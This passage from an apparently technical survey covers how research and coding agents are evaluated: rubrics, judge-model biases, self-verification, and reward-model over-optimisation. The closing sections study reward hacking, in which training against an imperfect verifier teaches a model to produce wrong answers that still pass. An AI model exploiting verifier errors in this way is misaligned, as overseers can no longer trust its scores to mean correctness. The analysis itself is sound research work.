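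Developers can also build rubrics from existing texts. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which draws on survey papers to grade answers to 21,400 research questions, with about 7.5 criteria per question. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Wikipedia article and follows links for up to three steps. A model then writes a research question, plus one criterion for each link, such as whether the report explains how two people or events are related. Each question has about 306 criteria. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57%.

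It's hard to say how bad 57% is, because a report can omit a Wikipedia link without leaving out anything the reader needs. The result also depends on who writes the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the original questions and criteria. When the researchers had Kimi K2.6 build a second version for ten cases, the scores of all four agents they compared fell by 12 to 18 points, and Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to establish that Claude Opus 5 had an unfair advantage, but they show that a coverage score means little unless the reader knows which questions and criteria it is based on.

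### Judge models and their biases

A grader, usually a judge model, still has to decide whether a report meets each criterion. The developer gives the model the report and the criteria, or gives it two reports and asks which is better.

According to earlier research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, and the order of two answers affects which one they prefer. The order effect is easier to address, because a developer can show the judge each pair in both orders or have it score each report separately.

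Self-preference is harder to remove, because an answer's style remains when its author's name is hidden. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and judge models compare the same anonymous answers to medical questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings had a negative average correlation with the specialists' (−0.20). The average correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

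Judges are also known to favour longer answers. In research reports, this bias is hard to separate from a legitimate preference, since a longer report often does cover more. A rubric without negative criteria makes the bias worse, because an extra paragraph can gain points but never lose any, even though it takes up more of the reader's time.

### How often do judges agree with experts?

A judge's agreement with experts means little unless we know how often experts agree with each other. Four studies measured both. *GDPval* covers professional work such as presentations and spreadsheets. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of reports and trained a model to write rubrics that predict their preferences. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used ten pairs of AI-written research reports.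 *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had financial analysts and a panel of three models apply individual rubric items to financial reports.

| Work graded | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Pairs of research reports, learned rubrics | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Pairs of AI-written research reports | 68% | 58% |
| Rubric items for financial reports | 84.8% | 81.1% |

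The percentages aren't directly comparable between rows, because it is easier to agree on whether a report gives a company's debt than on which of two reports is better.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, even if it catches nothing they miss. Suppose that on every pair, each expert independently gives the more common opinion with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 58% when q is 0.7. A judge that always gave the more common opinion would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time. The 68% in the third row is close to that, so the judge may just be more consistent than a single expert. Such a judge would still repeat any mistake that most experts make.

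The same calculation casts doubt on the claim in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* that 71.4% is a practical upper limit for a model trained on the experts' preferences. The claim would be true if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. If all pairs were equally contentious, the limit would be about 83%, and the 65.7% result would leave much more room for improvement.

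Overall agreement can also hide large differences between criteria. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney and a judge model scored the same patent drafts. The correlation between their scores was 0.72 overall but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, arguably the most important part of a patent. The judge's scores for claim strength were still close to the attorney's on average, which can happen when most drafts get similar scores, but that closeness doesn't help an agent choose the best draft.

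Choosing among candidate outputs is harder for a judge than ranking models. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judges scored outputs from 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of only 0.72. They were least consistent on the best outputs. A search agent that has written ten good reports has to choose among individual outputs, and a judge's success at ranking models is weak evidence that it can make that choice well.

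### An incomplete key penalises the better searcher

When a user asks for every item of some kind rather than a report, a grader can compare the agent's list with a reference list, but whoever compiled the reference list may have missed items too. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about which radio show hosted by the virtual singer KAF had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that there had never been a show, and another found a short series. A more systematic search later found several series with many more episodes.

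Suppose a drug has been tested in 60 trials, but the answer key lists only 40. An agent that finds exactly those 40 gets a perfect score. If it finds all 60, the 20 trials missing from the key are counted as errors, and its precision falls to 67%. The score therefore understates an agent's ability more as the agent finds more correct answers that the annotators missed.

A grader can partly fix this by looking up each unexpected trial and adding the real ones to the answer key, although the key may still be incomplete.

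Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the task. They ask which of an artist's songs has a title that produces a particular code when run through MD5, a standard scrambling function, instead of asking for all the songs, so the grader only has to check one answer. The agent still has to collect titles and try them one by one, because a search engine can't look up a song by this code. If one of N songs matches, an agent that tries them in random order needs (N + 1)/2 attempts on average.

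GPT-5, the best of nine models overall, solved 47.5% of the medium tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 20% of the hardest. Current models may do much better. The method is a good test of thoroughness, but it also lets the agent confirm that it has found the right song by computing the code itself. Agents normally have no such check. An agent looking for every trial of a drug, for example, can't confirm in this way that it has found the last one.

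### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Code can be checked with tests, but whether a change is good enough to use is a more open-ended question. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that attempts like these would take a person 26 minutes to fix on average, about a third of the time the original work took.

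In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

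After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or project standards, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

The adjustment is rough. The 68% is based on 47 changes, so chance could move it by about 13 points either way, and METR left this out of its error bars. But even if the true figure for human changes was 55%, a model with 34% approval would reach only 62% after adjustment, so chance error in the baseline is unlikely to explain the gap.

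The study doesn't show that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards, because it gave them one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may produce cleaner code. METR also found signs that approval was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

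Tests can also be too strict and reject valid solutions, as some in the Qwen Team's coding tasks did. OpenAI notes that this can happen because programmers often write tests to check one specific change. METR found few such cases. Maintainers reviewed code that the tests had rejected for 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one.

### The case for better rubrics and judges

These problems may be temporary. METR suggested in a 2025 study that the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if judge models can give useful feedback on qualities such as documentation. On this view, graders need more detailed criteria and better models to apply them, and both are becoming available.

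*FinResearchBench II* provides the best evidence for this, because it compared models with analysts who had about ten years of experience each, across 4,052 judgements. The models agreed with the analysts slightly more often than the analysts agreed with each other. The analysts were also divided on 60% of the items on which the models disagreed with each other, so a developer can use disagreement among the models as a sign that a criterion is unclear.

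In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues compared their scores with three experts' ratings of 72 reports. Counting how many criteria each report met gave a rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. Taking into account how the criteria related to each other raised it to 0.83, using the same reports and the same verdicts from the judge. Combining verdicts better can therefore make up for some of a rubric's weaknesses.

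*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with five annotators finding 97.5% of a judge's scores reasonable. But the annotators had already seen the judge's score and reasoning, and it's easier to accept a plausible score than to arrive at the same one independently.

These studies are good evidence that judges can apply many written criteria about as consistently as experts. They provide less evidence about whether the criteria were the right ones. An agent working for the council also has no rubric, and if it wrote one, it could overlook the depot's power connection in the rubric too.

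### Which criteria resist being written down?

Critical analysis is one of the hardest things to capture in a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) applied 931 expert-written criteria to reports on AI research. Judge models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth. A criterion can require a report to discuss the weaknesses of its evidence, but the quality of that discussion depends on what evidence the agent found and how it used that evidence in its argument.

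It's also hard to list in advance everything that could go wrong. For example, the list of errors that Wan and colleagues used for DeepVerifier is probably incomplete. On average, each of their two annotators found 63% of the errors the other found. If they worked independently, they missed about 14% of all errors, or roughly 90 beyond the 555 they recorded, and more if both tended to notice the obvious ones. A rubric based on this list can direct a verifier only to familiar kinds of mistakes.

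A rubric written beforehand can also fail to reward an unexpected discovery. Suppose the agent learns that a neighbouring town is about to sell twenty nearly new electric buses at half price. This could be the most valuable finding in the report, but it would earn no points because it isn't in the rubric. A judge could award points for "important findings not listed above", but would then have to decide what is important without any criteria.

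Other criteria depend on facts that only the reader knows. The council may have promised not to raise fares, or the mayor may need an answer that fits on one page. Sharma and colleagues found that missing implicit context was one of the main reasons leading agents met less than 68% of the study's criteria in 2025. The agent can ask about some of this before it starts, but the council may not think to mention the steep road to the hospital until it reads a report that assumes every route is flat.

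## Can a model catch its own mistakes?

An agent built on a weaker model can have a better model check its answers, but one built on the strongest available model can't. Although it can run programs and look things up, it still depends on the judgement of the model that wrote the answer. That model may notice a slip on a second reading, but if it misunderstood the problem, it may misunderstand it again.

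### Asking a model to reconsider

In 2023, several papers reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer and then answer again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. The experiments used the key to stop the process as soon as the answer was correct, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Replacing each wrong answer with up to two random guesses from the remaining options would have raised it to about 88%.

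When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers without the answer key, its accuracy on a sample of school maths problems from GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Few of its first answers were wrong, so it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Debate between copies of a model was less accurate than a majority vote using the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other over two rounds got 83.0% of GSM8K right with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%.

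In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a short program can check. In graph colouring, for example, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each method solved. Every method except the single answer had up to 15 rounds.

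| Puzzle | Single answer | GPT-4 criticises itself | Exact verifier reports only right or wrong | Same question repeated until an exact verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Stacking blocks, with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In a separate test as a judge, GPT-4 accepted about 4% of correct colourings and 7% of wrong ones, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that didn't exist. Graph colouring is in NP, so a colouring is easy to check in theory, but the verifier still has to carry out the procedure correctly.

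Self-criticism did help with stacking blocks, but it stopped helping when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. This suggests that GPT-4's checking depended on familiar wording. The last column shows that criticism was mostly unnecessary when an exact verifier was available, because asking the same question again worked about as well.

### What has changed since

Models that reason at length before answering now do much of their checking along the way. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of recent steps per reasoning trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. The checks of recent steps often corrected a mistake before it reached the answer. Earlier studies found that checks of a finished answer mostly end by restating it, whether or not it is right.

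Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that the models often corrected them, even models without special training in long reasoning (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). But planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, since they may be errors it would not have made.

Training can also improve checking directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. The failures of 2023 were therefore partly due to a lack of such training.

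Simply asking a model to review its answer again is still unreliable. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of self-correction without outside feedback as mixed and often negative, while external verification or stronger feedback improved results in every comparison it lists. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models flag more of their wrong answers with each round of review, but they also flag more correct ones and eventually break more answers than they fix.

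Agents that work in a command line can test their work by running it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten such agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. When they reported an error, there usually was one. But many wrong results passed their checks, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they detected.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's checking improves its answers. Its metric, the generation-verification gap, is the average quality of the answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers to one question, the gap is the precision ceiling minus the generator's solve rate.

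If the solve rate is 30% and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 30% to about 56%, a gap of about 26 points. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. A model that is right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. In the example, it is 26.25 / 70, or 37.5%.

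In one study, researchers drew 128 answers to each question from models of various sizes and had the same model check each answer. On mathematics problems, some of the smallest models gained nothing from their own checks. With certain ways of checking, the relative gain from checking grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

The gap was almost zero on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering added less than 0.3 points. A model needs to know the same fact to recognise a correct answer as to give one, so checking from memory adds little. A web search can help because it may supply a fact the model doesn't know.

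Sudoku should be the opposite case, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to produce. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of small four-by-four puzzles, and filtering raised that to 26%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, probably because they couldn't reliably follow the rules for checking a grid.

Song and colleagues also trained models on answers that had passed the models' own checks, then repeated the process. The gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds. Single attempts improved, but the chance of finding at least one correct answer in a large sample fell. Perhaps the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers, which a search agent needs on hard problems, and so stopped producing them.

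Combining different kinds of checks modestly improved accuracy. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each of three checks raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points.

### Two hundred candidates, fifty checks each

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested how well self-checking works with much more computing power. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then judged each solution up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting steps and proofs, then looked for errors. The solution's score was the share of checks it passed. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared each pair 100 times.

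| Benchmark | Questions | Single attempt correct | Majority vote correct | Self-checking correct | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601. A majority vote would have chosen the answer 1, which appeared 124 times. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while the highest pass rate for any wrong answer was 76%. A single check would have accepted that wrong answer about three times in four, so repeated checks were needed to tell the two apart reliably.

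On questions with at least one correct candidate, selection accuracy rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues call this "implicit scaling". They attribute it to some correct solutions being better argued than others and therefore easier to verify. Suppose one correct solution in five is clear enough to get a top score. A pool with one correct solution then has a 20% chance of containing a clear one, while a pool with ten has an 89% chance.

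A larger pool also contains more persuasive wrong solutions, which can make best-of-N worse, but on these four benchmarks Gemini's scores were good enough that the larger pool still helped overall.

Comparing candidate solutions helped because models often overlook an error when they read one solution, but can recognise it when pointed to its location. If two solutions first differ at the fifth line, the model can concentrate on that line. Without these comparisons, self-checking got 457 of the 500 MATH problems right, three fewer than a majority vote.

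The results come from a single run, and 15 AIME questions is a small sample. The full procedure cost about $650 per AIME question. Discarding weak candidates early reduced this to $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks reduced it to $12. With Flash as the checker, the system still solved 7 of the 15 questions.

Models were much worse at checking without such detailed instructions. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases from their experiments and asked other models whether each solution was correct. GPT-4o identified only 31% of the wrong solutions, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, identified 69%.

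### Better checkers, subtler mistakes

As models improve, they may get better at checking answers, which would make self-checking more useful, but their mistakes also become harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated these effects by having 15 models check each other's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers accepted correct answers. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often got a wrong answer and rejected a correct one. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught.

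The share of wrong solutions a verifier rejected depended heavily on the strength of the generator. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If both generators were right half the time and the verifier accepted 95% of correct solutions, about 75% of the accepted Llama solutions would be right, but only 53% of the accepted Qwen solutions.

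Stronger verifiers helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers' accuracy, averaged across correct and wrong solutions, levelled off at around 65% (chance is 50%). When the generator was strong, replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o also made little difference.

When a model that checks its own work improves, it becomes both a stronger generator and a stronger verifier, and these effects oppose each other. Song and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of better checking can be larger, at least on mathematics problems and with a suitable method. Their models and most of those in *Variation in Verification* had no special training in reasoning, so the balance may differ for current models.

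### When judges share a mistake

Asking several judges may catch fewer errors than expected, because they often accept the same wrong answers. In data that Iyengar analysed, at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. The judges accepted about 51% of wrong answers on average. If they had made their mistakes independently at that rate, six or more would have accepted only about 15% of the wrong answers.

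A majority vote strengthens whatever most judges already believe. Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k votes accepts. Iyengar shows that k votes lower the precision ceiling, compared with one vote, exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

In other words, voting does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

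In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of the candidate answers are correct. Every judge accepts the same 90% of these correct answers and rejects the rest, so voting doesn't change which of them are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and fool each judge 75% of the time, while the others fool each judge 5% of the time.

| Votes per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
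|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 47% | 56% |
| 3 | 90% | 51% | 54% |
| 9 | 90% | 57% | 51% |
| Very many | 90% | 60% | 50% |

A persuasive wrong answer has a 25% chance of being rejected with one vote, but only a 5% chance with nine. If each correct answer instead convinced a judge 60% of the time, every correct answer would pass with very many votes. The share of accepted answers that are correct would then rise from 46% to 53%, although more wrong answers would also pass.

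On MATH-500, using nine votes instead of one raised the acceptance rate by a relative 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for correct ones. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed, so the extra votes mostly didn't help. On the science questions in GPQA, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, which raised success by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question. A developer can find out whether extra votes help by collecting several votes on a small set of labelled answers.

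### What makes a second look informative?

A second check is more useful the more it catches wrong answers that passed the first. Suppose half of an agent's answers are correct, and a check accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 75% are correct. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise this to 90%. But if it instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers that passed the first, the figure rises only to 77%.

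Using a different model can make errors more independent, but different models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing the two models' answers raised coverage by 1.6 points, instead of the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

The same model can also learn more from a second look if it has new evidence. If an agent misremembers a company's revenue, it may only repeat the mistake when it rereads its answer, but it can correct the figure by opening the annual report. The agent can also ask a more specific question. With "Does this growth rate cover the years in its label?", the model knows which cells to check in a spreadsheet, while "Is this report correct?" is likely to produce only a general impression. Pairwise comparison helps in a similar way,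 because the model can ask about the differences between the two candidates.

### Testing agreement as well as disagreement

In VeriHarness, a system that Zhang and colleagues built for long office tasks, a single model attempts a task ten times and then checks its own results without an answer key or a rubric.

The researchers first compared ten runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. The comparison covered 1,692 individual claims, such as a figure or a legal conclusion. All ten runs gave the same answer on 917 of them, but 34% of those answers were wrong. On the other 775 claims, at least one run was right 74% of the time, while the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

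These figures imply that choosing better among the ten runs' answers could correct about 210 disputed claims that a vote would get wrong. For about 510 others, none of the runs had the right value, so an agent can correct those only by finding something missing from all its attempts.

VeriHarness therefore divides the checking between two processes that have no access to each other's work. In one example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two runs take 100 million from a draft report, one takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as US dollars. The first process examines the disagreement, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and chooses 120 million. The second checks what the runs agree on and finds from the source file that the currency should be euros. The model then reviews both sets of findings in a fresh context, picks the best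 run as a starting point, and corrects it.

The table gives average scores on five benchmarks. Every method except the single run had the same ten runs to work with.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Comparing runs in pairs | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Verifier with file access but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing a run | 51.6 | 53.7 |
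| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting a run | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best possible choice of run | 62.7 | 63.1 |

With corrections, VeriHarness gained 6.2 points over a single run with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude (before rounding). When it only chose among runs, without correcting them, it gained 4.4 and 4.1 points. A verifier with the same access to files, but without the procedure or its written advice, got about half of that gain. This verifier did barely better than comparing runs in pairs without opening the source files, so access to the files helped little without guidance on what to look for.

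Even VeriHarness achieved less than a third of the gain available from a perfect choice among the ten runs, although corrections can in principle exceed that gain by supplying values that no run contained.

Both processes contributed. With Claude, using both gave an average of 56.1, compared with 54.3 for investigating only the disagreements and 52.6 for challenging only the agreed claims. Merging the two processes into one context lowered the score by 0.8 points.

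The checks were cheap compared with the runs. Choosing a run cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and both choosing and correcting it cost about three times as much. The researchers spent over $100,000 on roughly 26,000 runs, or about $40 for each set of ten. Improving on a single run this way is therefore expensive, but an agent that already makes ten attempts can add the checks for much less.

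On APEX-Agents, challenging claims that the runs agreed on never led to the rejection of a claim that all ten had right, but it often failed to catch errors they shared. A model tends to stop checking at the point where it stopped when it did the task. In about 70% of the missed errors, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, and the error came in a later step.

Part of the remedy was a library of 18 short guides to common errors and how to check for them. Removing it lowered the average score by 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Claude. People wrote the original guides, but Claude could also improve them by studying graded failures on practice tasks. The improved library added 6.8 points on APEX-Agents tasks that Claude hadn't practised on, and 3.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark. One new rule was that repeating a calculation and getting the same result as the other runs doesn't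 confirm that the result is correct. Claude learned this from cases where it had confirmed a shared value that the benchmark's grader had marked wrong.

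## What happens when an agent is optimised against the check?

A verifier that is reliable enough to check an agent's answers may become unreliable once developers train the agent to score well on it. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the verifier made a mistake in its favour, and selection and training reward the high score in either case.

### Why optimisation finds the verifier's mistakes

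Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the score equals the candidate's true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, a candidate that scores s has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, because on average half of its lead is luck. Picking higher-scoring candidates still helps, but each extra point of score adds only half a point of expected quality.

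Training can do more harm than selection because it changes what the model produces. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 5% contain a persuasive error, and 35% are obviously wrong. The verifier has a 90% chance of accepting a correct answer each time it checks one, always accepts the persuasive errors, and never accepts the obvious ones. After each round, training makes the model's answers match the mix the verifier just accepted.

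| Rounds of training | Answers the verifier accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 60% |
| 1 | 91% | 92% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |
| 25 | 95% | 46% |
| 50 | 99% | 6% |

An agent that used this verifier only to select answers would stay at 92%, the ceiling set by the verifier's precision. Training begins with the same gain but then loses it, because each round slightly increases the share of wrong answers that always pass relative to correct answers that sometimes fail. If the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same answer, training would also stop at 92%, consistent with Dorner and colleagues' result. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the decline. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which an idealised form of training against a fixed verifier raises the reward while lowering correctness.

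Not every verifier error has this effect. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some researchers think training tolerates verifier errors and any hacking comes from the original model, while others think training amplifies it. The paper's own experiments suggest that much depends on how widely the same error can be exploited. Hacking increased when one error worked across many prompts, and training a separate copy of the model for each prompt removed this increase. A model can learn something general from a systematic error but not from a random one.

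### Why train against a verifier at all?

The alternative is to train the model to imitate an expert's solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be much less efficient. It compares a model trained on n correct expert solutions with one that writes n solutions of its own. An annotator marks those solutions, the marks are used to train a verifier, and the model then learns to satisfy the verifier.

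If a model may write up to H tokens per problem, imitation can fall short of the expert by an amount on the order of H/√n. With verification, the shortfall is at most on the order of H/n. Ignoring constants, these are 100 and 1 when H = n = 10,000. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the methods grows as √H. The reward in the proof counts the tokens left over after the model reaches the right answer, so faster solutions earn more.

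Imitation does badly here because an expert may solve similar problems in many ways, some direct and some roundabout. The imitator has to learn the roundabout ones too, while a model trained on rewards can concentrate on the solutions that get the highest reward.

The proof requires the original model's solutions to vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its own average, and n must be at least proportional to H. The expert must not differ too much from the original model, so imitating a far better expert could still work best.

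In a small experiment in which a model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens, imitation worked better than training against a verifier when the original model's solutions varied little. Setlur and colleagues attribute this mainly to a less accurate verifier. With a fixed amount of training data, the verifier also became less accurate as solutions grew longer, and the model probably began to exploit it. When data was added as solutions grew longer, training against the verifier continued to outperform imitation. The proof also uses a cautious algorithm, which trains the model to do well under the least favourable verifier that still fits the annotator's marks.

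### How far can a reward model be pushed?

Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of many answers to see when exploitation outweighs improvement. Paying people to judge them would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the large model's score as the true reward.

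They measured the distance from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their answers diverge. With d = √KL, the true reward R closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The gain peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-N and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

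For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the distance grows very slowly with the number of candidates. The table shows a made-up case with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The curves that Sarkar and Baichoo measured barely fell within 64 samples, perhaps partly because d grows slowly with the number of samples and is only about 1.8 at 64.

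Independent noise can't explain the peak, because under the noise formula quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the trade-off between distance and true reward, and worked much like stopping early. These results leave out another source of error, which is that people's labels may not match what they really want.

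### What do more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but not by how much in general. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the optimised model may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

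Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

K limits the gain because a model that stays close to its starting point can't shift much probability towards its best answers. M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above average, so even a perfect choice among the compared answers gains no more than that. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons comes close to the limit.

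For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the number of candidates, N, can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons before adding more candidates stops helping.

In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This 500-fold increase raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or only about 1.4 times. Doubling it from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. (The fitted curves include a constant, so the measured gain need not rise by exactly the same factor.)

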